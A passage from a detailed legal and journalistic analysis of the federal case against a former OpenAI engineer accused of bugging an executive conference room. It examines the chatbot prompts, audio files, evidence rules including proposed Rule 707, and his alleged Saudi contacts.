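The order of events could still matter to the defence. If a model produced Alfozan's name early on and staff then searched the September footage for him, they would have found him but might not have counted how often his colleagues passed the same door. His lawyers will want to know what OpenAI asked the model and whether it suggested anyone else. Prosecutors must hand over evidence favourable to the defendant that they or the FBI hold, but this duty does not normally extend to a private company's files. The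 defence might have to subpoena OpenAI for the prompts and answers, and a judge can refuse a subpoena that looks like a speculative search for evidence.

### Leads, evidence and proposed Rule 707

An investigative lead is anything that suggests where investigators should look next, such as an anonymous tip, a hunch or a chatbot's guess. It does not have to be reliable enough for court, because the case depends on what investigators find when they follow it. Evidence shown to a jury has to satisfy the rules of evidence, and the other side can challenge it. If a model pointed OpenAI towards Alfozan and a camera then filmed him looking behind the television, prosecutors can play the video without using the model's output as evidence.

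They would have more trouble presenting the jury with an AI model's conclusion that Alfozan planted the recorder. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a human expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The expert must then defend it under cross-examination, which a model cannot do in any comparable way.

The hearsay rule might not exclude the model's conclusion. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a location marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The court left questions of accuracy to the rules on authentication, under which the party offering a machine's output can show that the process behind it gives accurate results. A mapping program can pass that test fairly easily, but prosecutors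 would probably struggle to show the same for a general-purpose model that somebody had asked to work out who planted a bug.

Proposed Rule 707 would address this situation directly. Under the draft released for public comment in August 2025, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four tests of Rule 702 if a human giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the rules committee's example of a patient in a malpractice suit who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed something.

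The rule is not in force and will not be by January. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee wanted more advice and planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

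The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, because courts already apply the expert-testimony rules to sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without a human expert to explain it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Google Earth decision supports her claim, at least in courts bound by it.

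Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" in the draft with "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording clarifies why Rule 707 would hardly affect the other AI evidence against Alfozan. A chatbot log is a computer record of what somebody typed, and the jury would draw its own conclusions from it.

### The questions about meeting rooms

Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. The dates come from the BBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). He also allegedly asked where executives and outside partners held meetings. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) also lists schedules and people's locations. Gioino reports that the tool was an internal OpenAI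 AI agent and that one question concerned rooms for six or more people.

Attributing these questions to Alfozan should be fairly easy. Employees normally reach internal tools through a company login, and OpenAI could give its own records to the FBI without a warrant. Someone else could have used his laptop while he was away from his desk, but that is less likely when the questions are spread over a month.

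The purpose of the queries is harder to establish. Employees often look up room sizes and calendars to find somewhere to meet. Alfozan also said online that he worked on the "Agents Platform" team. If that team built products like the productivity tool, he might have asked it a range of questions to test its answers. Someone looking for a free room would be less likely to ask where partners usually met, though someone arranging a partner visit might.

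Alfozan reportedly asked, "can you list today's meeting in this room". Which room he meant could matter a lot. If he meant an ordinary meeting room near his desk, he may only have wanted to know when it would be free, but he would have had much less reason to ask about the executive conference room.

The press has quoted only a few of the questions. An engineer who uses an assistant all day may send it hundreds of questions in a month, and a few of those could look suspicious in hindsight. The complete log would show whether he repeatedly asked about executives' meetings. Prosecutors could also check how many other engineers asked similar questions.

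Gioino asked OpenAI whether these questions had alerted the company before its staff found the recorder, but OpenAI had not replied when she published. If they had, that might explain why the security team searched that room on 30 September.

### The prompts about building a recorder

The second set of queries is more damaging. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the prosecutors' release, somebody used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife between 24 and 30 September to ask about building, testing, hiding and remotely operating an audio recorder. The prompts covered continuous recording, live listening and encryption of the memory card. Gioino reports that later prompts covered a second unit and then a third.

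The second recorder, reportedly found in Alfozan's bag, fits that sequence. No report up to 3 December mentions a third. He may never have built one, or investigators may not have found it.

Some of these prompts could have an innocent explanation. Engineers build gadgets at home, and Alfozan was due to start parental leave in October, so a recorder with live listening might have been a baby monitor. Encryption would be a little unusual for that, though some engineers encrypt even home projects.

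The prompts of 27 and 28 September are hard to reconcile with this explanation. According to the release, the account's user asked about the recorder that OpenAI later found, and the prompts included its "unique MAC address" and "custom header". A MAC address is a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a network, and manufacturers normally give each device its own. The custom header was probably a distinctive label in the recorder's software or files.

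OpenAI's staff did not find the recorder until 30 September. Whoever wrote those prompts therefore had details of that particular device before the company knew it existed, and a stranger could hardly have guessed them. The person could have built the recorder, had it in front of them, or learned the details from someone who had it.

The match does not depend on the unreadable memory card, because a circuit board of this kind usually stores its MAC address in the chip, where an examiner can read it. A chance match seems very unlikely, but software can make a device report a different address, so the defence will probably want its own expert to check both the board and the log.

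The dates of the prompts are also consistent with the date of the recorder's firmware. The first reported prompt came four days before somebody compiled the firmware on 28 September, which is enough time for an experienced engineer to write it with a chatbot's help. Some prompts came after OpenAI's estimated installation date and may concern the second or third unit.

The prompts would also help prosecutors prove intent. ABC News reports a claim in the detention memo that Alfozan rigged the recorder so it would not appear in the television's settings, and the "power-only" prompt would support that claim. A jury that believed Alfozan wrote the prompts would have little reason to think the recorder was in the room by accident, though it would still not know whom the recordings were for.

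### Whose account it was, and how investigators got the logs

Reports describe the account differently. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, prosecutors associate it with Alfozan's wife and say it shared "multiple identifiers and attributes" with his own account. Gioino writes that it referred to his personal account and that the two shared unique identifiers and IP usage, meaning they had used some of the same internet connections. Her headline says he used "his wife's AI chatbot". ABC News, summarising the detention memo, reports that he allegedly set the account up. Pandey writes that the wife did the research herself, but the complaint does not allege this, and prosecutors have not charged her.

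It could matter whether Alfozan created the account or only used it. If he opened it in his wife's name and used it only to ask about the recorder, that would look like an attempt to keep the prompts out of his own history. If she had used the account for years and her own questions are mixed in with those about the recorder, the log would show only that at least one of them wrote those prompts. Investigators with the full history should know which it was.

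Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. It could have been ChatGPT, but Gioino says this is unknown, and the release names no product.

If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI already had the prompts on its systems. It could have read the MAC address from the recorder and searched users' chats for it. That would be a direct way to learn "where it had come from", and it would fit the company's statement about using its models. It would also mean that OpenAI had searched customers' conversations to investigate an employee. OpenAI has not said it did this, and it is speculation until somebody names the chatbot.

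If another company ran the chatbot, the FBI probably got the prompts with a search warrant, which is the usual way to obtain the content of a user's messages. Agents can get a warrant in a day, so they could have obtained the prompts quickly enough to quote them in the complaint that the court unsealed on 13 October. Investigators might also have found the prompts on a laptop that OpenAI took back from Alfozan.

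The defence could challenge each route on different grounds. Federal law lets an email provider disclose messages without a warrant when the provider needs to protect its own rights or property, but it is less settled how that law applies to chatbot prompts. If the FBI asked OpenAI to search the chats, the defence could raise the same Fourth Amendment objection that it could raise to the search of the bag.

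Seeking to exclude the prompts as the product of an illegal search could also conflict with Alfozan's defense at trial. Under *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), a defendant can challenge a search only if it violated his own rights. Alfozan would probably have to claim some private interest in the account, while his best argument at trial may be that it belonged to somebody else. *Simmons v. United States* (1968) eases this problem by barring prosecutors from using what a defendant says in support of such a challenge as evidence of his guilt. They might still be able to use it to contradict him if he told the jury something different.

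### Who typed the prompts

Prosecutors can show the jury the prompts without first convincing the judge that Alfozan wrote them. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that he did, and the shared identifiers may well be enough. The jury can still decide that the link is too weak.

A shared internet connection is weak evidence by itself. Married couples normally use the same home network, so their accounts would show the same IP addresses no matter who was typing. Shared device identifiers are better evidence because they suggest that both accounts were used on the same phone or computer, but couples share devices too. A reference to Alfozan's own account might mean that he was logged in, or only that his wife mentioned it.

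The physical evidence gives prosecutors a stronger argument. If the jury accepts the footage of 5 October and the board from the bag, Alfozan is much more likely to have written the prompts than anyone else who could have used the account. The prompts in turn make an innocent explanation for the board less likely. But the defence can point out that this does not rule out two people having worked on the recorder.

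Press reports give only the dates of the prompts, but the times could largely settle who wrote them. If a prompt came from OpenAI's office network on the afternoon of 28 September, when cameras reportedly showed Alfozan near the conference room, he almost certainly wrote it. If one came from the couple's home during those hours, somebody else probably did.

Alfozan's wife may know who wrote the prompts, but the jury might not hear from her. Under *Trammel v. United States* (1980), a husband or wife can refuse to testify against the other in a federal criminal trial, and prosecutors say she has left the country. Neither of his lawyers has said publicly who wrote the prompts.

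### The ChatGPT question in the Palisades fire case

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles won a case in which a question to ChatGPT became an issue. They accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a small fire on New Year's Day 2025 that smouldered underground for nearly a week and flared up again as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. According to an investigator's affidavit described in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026), he asked ChatGPT while he was calling 911 whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes, and ChatGPT answered yes.

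A man might ask that question because he had dropped a cigarette and was frightened, or because he had set a fire on purpose and wanted a record pointing to an accident. The investigator had ruled out a cigarette as the cause, but according to Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steven Haney, prosecutors themselves put forward a cigarette theory at the second trial. Haney said this contradicted their earlier claim that Rinderknecht had used a lighter, and showed they were uncertain how the fire began.

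Jonathan Rinderknecht's first trial ended in a mistrial on 26 June 2026, with ten jurors favouring acquittal (AP, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, 2026). A second jury convicted him on 20 November of destroying property by fire and of arson affecting property used in interstate commerce. He faces between five and 40 years in prison, and the judge is due to sentence him on 17 March 2027. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, so the conviction gives little indication of how much the ChatGPT question influenced the verdict.

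Alfozan's lawyers would find it harder than Rinderknecht's to dispute what the prompts mean. A request for help hiding a recorder is much less ambiguous than a question about fault, and some of the prompts reportedly matched the device behind the television. They could more easily dispute who typed the prompts. Rinderknecht testified, but Alfozan may choose not to. His jury would then have to decide who typed them from the times of the prompts, the device records and whatever else was in the account.

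## The audio files, transcripts and photographs

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI in September 2026. They filed this account on 23 November, the day before Tse agreed to free him. The files are the first reported evidence that anyone captured speech at the company, because examiners could not read anything on the recorder's memory card. But OpenAI estimates that the recorder was installed on about 28 September, and prosecutors say the recordings span the month. If both are right, another device must have made the earlier recordings.

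### What prosecutors say is on the computer

The fullest public version of the prosecutors' description is in a CNBC story, which Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes at length. They described "dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations that occurred at OpenAI". "Hundreds" therefore refers to all the audio files on the computer, not just the OpenAI recordings. The rest could be voice notes, lectures or music, or they could be test recordings from someone building a recorder, which would be much worse for Alfozan.

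Even "dozens" may overstate the number of meetings, because a recorder that starts when somebody talks and stops when the room goes quiet can split one meeting into many files. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* lists a prompt about "speech-triggered recording" among the chatbot prompts that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan.

A figure of 160 hours has also circulated for the audio. It does not appear in the parts of CNBC's story relayed by Slashdot or by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), and it is unclear whether it counts all the files or only those from OpenAI. The average length would be about half an hour if it covers all 300 files, which would be unremarkable for meetings and voice notes, but more than three hours if it covers only the 50 OpenAI recordings, which would suggest that somebody left a device running. September had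 21 working days, or about 168 office hours, so 160 hours of OpenAI audio would cover nearly all the office hours in the month.

The reported subjects of the recordings include customers, AI safety and a briefing involving a foreign government. Customers and safety come up in many meetings at an AI company, including ones an engineer would attend. The briefing is harder to explain as a meeting of that kind, and according to the affidavit, OpenAI used the executive conference room for briefings with government officials. If the recording came from that room and Alfozan was not invited, it could be among the most damaging files. The government involved and the date of the briefing would also matter.

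The files are easier to connect to Alfozan than the chatbot prompts are, because prosecutors say the files were on his own computer rather than in an account associated with his wife. Somebody else could still have used the computer or sent him the files. The computer's login history and the folders where he kept his own work should help show whether that happened.

### The recordings from before 28 September

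The recorder probably didn't make the recordings from early September, because the first reported chatbot prompt about building one dates from 24 September. An earlier version could have existed, but prosecutors have not publicly described one.

The simplest alternative to a hidden recorder is a phone. Alfozan could have recorded meetings he attended, or left a phone or laptop recording in a room after he walked out. He could also have saved the audio of video calls or copied OpenAI's own recordings. The legal consequences would be very different, because federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in. In the passages relayed from CNBC, prosecutors do not say how the earlier recordings were made, which rooms they came from or whether Alfozan attended any of the meetings.

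Prosecutors' phrase "at OpenAI" could also cover a team meeting beside Alfozan's desk as well as the executive conference room. An engineer who recorded two of his own meetings a day to help him take notes would have about 40 recordings by the end of September. He might have broken company policy and California law, but he would not have bugged the executives.

Investigators can probably find out which of these happened. Calendar invitations should show whether he was due at a meeting, and his voice on the recording would show that he was there. They can also compare the dates of the recordings with the days cameras filmed him near the executive conference room. If he was outside the room while a meeting inside was recorded, that would support the prosecutors' account. If most of the files contain his own voice, the collection would look much less like surveillance.

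The questions Alfozan allegedly asked the productivity tool in August and September may help with the earlier dates. If he asked where a meeting was and a recording of it later appeared on his computer, the question would look like preparation. Prosecutors have not publicly matched any question to a recording.

Recordings from 28 to 30 September could matter more than all the earlier ones. If one captured a meeting in the executive conference room that Alfozan did not attend, it would be strong evidence that the recorder worked and that its audio reached him. It could also partly make up for the unreadable memory card. The Jerusalem Post writes that the device worked for several days, but no reported evidence establishes that it recorded anything.

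OpenAI's staff found the recorder still plugged into the television, so any audio from it would have had to reach the computer without the last memory card it held. According to the Jerusalem Post, the prompts covered access through a web browser, so somebody may have downloaded files over a wireless connection. Another prompt was about how to "decrypt and recover recordings from the removed card", which would require someone to go back for the card or swap it for another. A wireless transfer might have left traces in OpenAI's network logs, unless the recorder used its own connection.

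The audio files may show how and when they were made. The prompts reportedly mentioned saving "compressed WAV recordings", whereas an iPhone's built-in voice recorder normally saves M4A files. Files often include their creation date and sometimes the name of the software that created them, although copying or converting them can change both. Examiners can sometimes also date a recording by comparing its background mains hum with power grid records, because the frequency of mains electricity drifts slightly from moment to moment.

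### What a jury could hear

If the formal charge covers only the recorder behind the television, prosecutors would have to offer the earlier recordings as evidence of other acts. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b) would bar them from arguing that a man who recorded one meeting was likely to bug another, but they could use the recordings to show intent, planning or who installed the recorder. The judge could still exclude the recordings if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed their value as evidence.

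If the charge covers all of September, the earlier recordings could be direct evidence of the offence. Prosecutors would then need to show that at least one of them was an illegal interception, which again raises the question of whether Alfozan was in the room.

The Wiretap Act generally keeps illegally intercepted speech out of court, but only someone who took part in the conversation, or at whom the interception was aimed, can ask a judge to exclude it under that law. Alfozan therefore probably could not use the rule to suppress recordings he is accused of making of other people's meetings. He might still be able to challenge the search of his computer, for example by arguing that the warrant was too broad.

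OpenAI has reason to worry about which recordings prosecutors play in a public courtroom. In an eavesdropping trial, prosecutors could avoid disclosing much confidential information by choosing extracts with little sensitive content. This would be harder in a trade secret case, because the jury would need to understand the information well enough to decide whether it was a trade secret.

### The transcripts, uploads and photographs

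Prosecutors also reportedly described AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Transcribing and sorting dozens of recordings would suggest, more than the recordings alone would, that somebody meant to use them. It would also make it quick to find every mention of a customer or a research project.

The sorting could also have been automatic, since many transcription tools date, title and summarize each file by default. If Alfozan sorted the transcripts himself, the categories could be strong evidence of his purpose. Folders named after his own projects would fit ordinary note-taking, but it would be hard to explain why he had named any after executives or competing companies. The publicly reported description does not include the categories.

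Transcripts are a poor substitute for the audio in court because speech-to-text software can get technical terms wrong, attribute words to the wrong speaker and insert words where there was only noise. To prove what a recording contains, prosecutors normally have to produce the recording itself, and can then give jurors a checked transcript to follow. If an online service made the transcripts, its logs could show who uploaded the audio and when, and the service may have kept another copy.

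Moon reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service. An upload puts a copy online that the account holder can open from other devices, but it doesn't show that anyone else received the file. Dropbox can also upload everything in a chosen folder automatically, so Alfozan may not have chosen to upload each file individually.

The account's sharing records would be more revealing. Investigators can ask Dropbox whether anyone created a link to the files, invited another user into a folder or opened the account from an unfamiliar place. A download in Riyadh while Alfozan was in San Francisco would change the case considerably. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged anything like that or named anyone who received the audio, transcripts or photographs. Their public allegations trace the files only to Alfozan's own computer and storage, which does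 not prove that he kept everything to himself.

Moon also reports the allegation that he photographed confidential files. Photographing a screen with a phone can avoid the records that company systems keep of downloads and emails. But people also photograph screens because it is quick, and an engineer has legitimate access to plenty of confidential material. It would help to know how many files he photographed, whether they concerned his own work and whether he had permission to open them. The photographs' dates could show whether he took them around the time of the recordings or throughout his 14 months at the company.

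Photographing a document is not interception, because it captures no speech, so the photographs do little to prove the current charge. They could matter more in a trade secret case, where a document would be easier to identify and value than a remark in a meeting.

### What somebody could learn from the meetings

Of the subjects executives reportedly discussed in the room, research may be the most valuable to an outsider, especially research that failed. If OpenAI spent months on a training method and gave it up, a competitor who learned that could avoid repeating the work. Published papers rarely include such failures. A product's launch date or price is useful mainly until the launch. A rival could learn from talk about customers which companies were unhappy or what discount OpenAI was prepared to offer them.

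Discussions of AI safety could reveal which tests a model had failed, or how people had got round its safeguards. That could help someone misuse the model before OpenAI fixed it. Discussions of security arrangements would also be sensitive, though these are not among the reported subjects of the recordings. Knowing who can reach the company's most important systems, and which checks staff find inconvenient, could help someone plan a later theft.

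A briefing involving a foreign government might reveal more about that government than about OpenAI. It could show what officials wanted to buy or what worried them about AI. Some of that information might belong to the government, so OpenAI could not necessarily claim it as its own trade secret.

None of this is equivalent to having a model's weights, which would let a thief run the model without repeating the research or training. Someone who only heard executives discuss the model would still need researchers, data and many chips to build anything like it. A microphone also could not realistically capture the weights of a large model, which consist of billions of numbers or more. Meetings can still reveal things that weights don't, such as what the company plans to build next and why.

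### OpenAI's October statement

The November disclosures do not contradict OpenAI's October statement that it had "no indications" of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations concern recorded conversations and internal documents, which the statement did not mention. A recording of executives discussing a model does not contain its weights, and a conversation about a customer is different from the data that customer stores with OpenAI.

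The photographs could be an exception. If any of the confidential files contained source code or customer records, the October statement would need correcting. Moon's report does not describe the files' contents.

OpenAI also knew less in October than prosecutors did by late November. It could check its own systems for unusual downloads, but it could not normally search an employee's personal computer or private Dropbox account. Its answer may have described its logs accurately but left out photographs taken with a phone.

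News reports up to 3 December include no update to the statement. OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNBC asked about Alfozan's planned release, according to Bot Mutiny, but that question was about bail. The October statement is therefore weak evidence about what the later searches found. OpenAI could make the statement much more useful by saying whether it has reviewed the photographs and still stands by what it said.

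### The dispute over trade secrets

Rizk said in the release motion that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" of trade secret theft. Prosecutors then said many of the OpenAI recordings involve discussions of "what may be trade secrets".

Bot Mutiny compared the two statements and noted that CNBC did not say whether they conflict. They appear to, but both could be true. Prosecutors may have made the admission before they found the recordings or finished listening to them. Hundreds of files take time to review, and an FBI agent may not recognise a valuable research idea in them. Or prosecutors may have known about the recordings and meant only that they had no proof of theft.

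The statements would conflict if prosecutors already knew what was on the recordings when they told the defence they had nothing new. The quoted passage gives only Rizk's account of the admission, so it would help to have the exact words and to know when investigators first opened the files. If investigators had been listening to them for weeks, Rizk could fairly ask why prosecutors disclosed them the day before a hearing on his client's release.

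The recordings weaken the defence's argument that there is no new evidence. Dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings were on a former employee's computer, and trade secret investigators would have to take that seriously, even if some of the recordings have an innocent explanation. They do not yet prove theft, partly because Alfozan may have been entitled to hear some of what they contain. OpenAI's staff will probably have to go through the audio and identify what was secret, since they know what the company had already published and who was allowed to know the rest.

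## Saudi contacts and the planned move to Riyadh

Prosecutors have described a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to hire Alfozan, and a family trip to Riyadh, booked on one-way tickets, that was three days away when the FBI arrested him. No filing described in press reports up to 3 December alleges that Saudi Arabia ordered the recordings or received any of them. Prosecutors gathered this material mainly to argue that he might flee, so it contains much more about his ties to Saudi Arabia than about any motive for bugging a room.

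### The messages with a royal and a ministry

Prosecutors wrote in the detention memo that Alfozan and the royal, whom they did not name, were in frequent contact over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026, as recently as 5 October, according to ABC News. The royal told him that an AI initiative was starting in Saudi Arabia, asked him to join it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would stay until his stock vested, when he would own the shares he had been promised.

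"Throughout 2025" would include the six months before Alfozan joined OpenAI in July. If that is accurate, the royal knew him before he had any access to the company. The messages from that summer could show whether the royal encouraged him to take the OpenAI job or was disappointed that he had, which would make a large difference to how their relationship looks.

In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" and Alfozan answered "100". Prosecutors read this as agreement, and it probably was, since "100" is common shorthand for "100 percent". But it is easy to agree with a patriotic remark from a royal, and Alfozan did not accept a job in that reply.

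His answer about the stock is more informative because a lot of money was at stake. Prosecutors put his pay at OpenAI at $385,000 a year plus a $2.2 million profit-sharing package, according to WIRED reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. The vesting dates are not public. He had less reason to come back from Riyadh if a large share vested around September 2026, roughly a year after he started, but a permanent move in October would have cost him a lot of money if most of the package was still years from vesting.

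The last reported contact was on 5 October, the same day a camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television and security staff found the second recorder in his bag. The timing may be a coincidence, because the two wrote to each other often. Prosecutors have not publicly described what the two discussed that day. If Alfozan had mentioned a missing device, the detention memo would have been an obvious place to quote him.

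Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that he was also in touch with representatives of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, which handles telecoms and digital policy. Focal News is a small local site, and its article repeats KQED's mistake about the 5 October footage, so it may not be an independent account. KQED quotes the prosecutors' motion of 25 November and reports that it cites extensive communications with Saudi officials. Neither outlet says what the ministry messages were about, and a request for OpenAI's product plans would matter far more to the case than an invitation to speak at a conference.

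### Why a Saudi recruiter would want him

Saudi Arabia has been spending heavily to become a centre for AI. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, committed $36.2 billion to AI in 2025, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East*. Humain, a state-backed AI company, planned $77 billion of infrastructure and a $10 billion venture fund, and aimed to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*.

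It is harder to hire engineers who have worked at a leading AI company than to buy chips and buildings, and few of those engineers are Saudi citizens. A recruiter could therefore have pursued Alfozan for two years without wanting OpenAI's secrets.

Humain was also in talks with American companies, including OpenAI, about investments, chip purchases and joint ventures, PYMNTS reported. The talks could have been a motive for spying, since a negotiator would like to know what the other side says in private, or a reason not to try, because a bug traced to Riyadh might end them. Neither article connects Humain or the wealth fund with Alfozan.

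### RAED Ventures and Echelon

RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm, lists Alfozan as a venture partner, according to 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. The firm announced on 8 February 2025, five months before he started at OpenAI, that he had joined as one of about 20 venture partners. His photograph was still on its website in mid-October 2026, but the firm had not told Fortune whether he still worked with it.

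OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it allowed Alfozan to hold an outside investment role. If he disclosed the role and the company approved it, the position itself would be unremarkable, since many technology workers advise investors on the side.

In that role, he could still have used what executives said for his own purposes. Someone who helps choose startups would benefit from knowing which products OpenAI was about to launch, because a launch can ruin a small company that sells the same thing. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that he passed anything to RAED.

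According to Bot Mutiny, CNBC reported that the firm lists Prince Khalid Bin Bader Al Saud as a fellow partner, but CNBC did not report any accusation against him. No reported filing identifies him as the royal in the WhatsApp messages. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, and a shared listing on a firm's website is not enough to show that he is the one in the messages.

"Echelon AI" most likely refers to Echelon, a Riyadh startup that Prince Khalid founded in 2025. It helps Saudi companies and government bodies adopt AI technology from international suppliers. Its investors include RAED and the American venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI startup Echelon secures backing from East40, RAED Ventures and Avra* (2026). No reported filing links Alfozan to Echelon or names it as the initiative the royal wanted him to join.

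### The "Riyadh tasks" note and the tickets

Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. The tasks included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son, ABC News reports.

Alfozan had one-way tickets for himself, his wife and his son to fly from San Francisco to Riyadh, via Istanbul, on 12 October. The day before his arrest, prosecutors asked the court to keep the warrant secret. They argued that he had the means to flee and would have a reason to leave sooner if he learned of the case, according to Internetua's *Заарештований інженер OpenAI вимагає заставу та заперечує план втечі* (2026).

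In that reply, filed on 16 October, his lawyers wrote that he bought his ticket on 13 September. That was the day he last edited the note, 17 days before OpenAI found the recorder and 26 days before his arrest. If the date is right, he booked before any investigation existed, so he was not fleeing one. Pernik had already told the press that the ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The airline's records should easily show when he bought it.

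The early booking does not rule out another suspicion, that he planned to record the executives and then leave. Someone with that plan could well have bought the tickets first. His alleged questions about meeting rooms started on 17 August, before he bought the tickets. The reported prompts about building a recorder began on 24 September, 11 days after the purchase, and OpenAI estimates that the recorder was in place by 28 September, two weeks before the flight.

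The defence says he has bought one-way tickets for years because he often had to return early for urgent work, and booking the return later was cheaper than changing it. According to Internetua, he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, so there should be many past bookings to check. If most of them were one-way, the ticket for 12 October would have almost no value to a jury as evidence.

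The defence attributes the date to his wife's immigration status. According to the filing, she could not stay in the United States beyond 12 October because her work permission had ended. WIRED reported, according to Bot Mutiny, that she had to leave to renew a student visa. Both accounts can be true, because foreign graduates may work for a limited time under student status and then have a short period to leave or change status.

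The two sides also disagree about when his parental leave began. According to ABC News's summary of the detention memo, it started on 12 October, while the defence said 19 October. The length of the leave and the date OpenAI expected him back matter more than the one-week difference, but neither is public.

The note is harder for the defence to explain than the ticket because it mentions looking for a job, which people do not usually do for a visit. That item suggests that at least his wife expected to stay a while, which would make sense if she could no longer work in California. The other items are easier to explain, since a family spending several months in Riyadh might want an apartment, and a Saudi father would ordinarily want a Saudi passport for his son.

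A long stay in Riyadh could have complicated Alfozan's path to American citizenship, which his lawyers said he was close to obtaining. An absence of more than six months can break the continuous residence that an applicant needs. If he had already applied, a permanent move in October would have put the application at risk.

### How his family left

Alfozan's wife and son left the United States soon after his arrest. News reports conflict on who bought their tickets, partly because they seem to describe more than one booking, most likely three.

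| Booking | Who reportedly arranged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One-way tickets for the family via Istanbul, 12 October | Alfozan, on 13 September, according to the defence | The FBI arrested him on 9 October and he did not fly |
| Tickets for his wife and son, a few days after the arrest | The Saudi government, according to prosecutors | His wife left sooner, on another flight |
| The flight his wife and son took | Her sister's husband, who works for the Saudi navy, according to lawyers for both sides | They left without Alfozan |

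Lawyers for both sides accept that the sister's husband booked the flight she took and that he works for the navy, according to WIRED. They disagree about what his job implies. Nas Yasin, another of Alfozan's lawyers, said the husband acted in a personal capacity.

He is probably the "Saudi military official" in other reports. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports the allegation that such an official bought business-class tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. The phrase is accurate for a naval employee, but readers unaware of the family connection will picture something closer to an evacuation.

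ABC News reports in the same article that a military official booked and paid for the flight and that the Saudi government allegedly paid for it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the official booked another flight after an earlier one was cancelled, which may be why his booking has been confused with the government's. A payment record would show whether the money came from a relative's card or a state account. None of these reports gives the route of the flight she took.

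Yasin also said that the wife had just obtained a visitor visa and planned to return to California as early as 20 October. It is unclear whether she did. She had left to renew a student visa, so it is slightly odd that she got a visitor visa, which would not let her study or work, but it may have been the quickest way back to her husband. Prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing.

### Direction by the Saudi state

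Several facts would fit an operation run from Riyadh. Alfozan had been in contact with a royal and a ministry, and prosecutors say one of the recordings involved representatives of a foreign government. After the arrest, the Saudi state allegedly bought tickets for his family, and its Los Angeles consulate offered to cover his bail.

The messages fit this reading poorly. Anyone running a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, but the royal kept asking when he would leave. Alfozan said he was staying because of his stock. A state might want an employee to collect what he could on his way out, but prosecutors have quoted no request that he bring anything.

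If prosecutors had found an instruction, they had good reason to quote it in the detention memo, because it would have been their best argument for keeping him in jail. The memo doesn't quote one, which is some evidence that they had not found one by 18 October. This doesn't prove that no instruction was given, since WhatsApp messages can be set to disappear, a call leaves no text, and prosecutors may hold material back while an investigation continues.

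Using tools as simple as a $14 board and a chatbot is weaker evidence against a state operation than it seems, because the Twitter employees whom prosecutors accused of helping Saudi Arabia allegedly relied on their ordinary work access.

The help Alfozan received after his arrest does not indicate that he was a spy, since other Saudis in trouble have received similar help. A Saudi consulate put up $100,000 towards bail for Abdulrahman Noorah, a student accused over a fatal hit-and-run in Oregon, and nobody suggested that he was an agent. Noorah later disappeared, which gave the court a reason to worry that Alfozan would not return for trial.

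Alfozan's lawyers reject the theory. The release motion complains of "speculation", and Pernik said there was no evidence that his client was spying for Saudi Arabia or doing anything covert. He described the conference room as "an open room where anybody could work in", according to Bot Mutiny. This contradicts the prosecutors' claim that Alfozan had no authority to enter. OpenAI's room policy could show who is right, though permission to work in the room would not be permission to leave a recorder there.

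Tse was unpersuaded by the espionage theory at the hearing on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors had presented ties between Alfozan and the Saudi government but no evidence that he had worked for it, so the newspaper's report that they presented no proof of ties goes too far.

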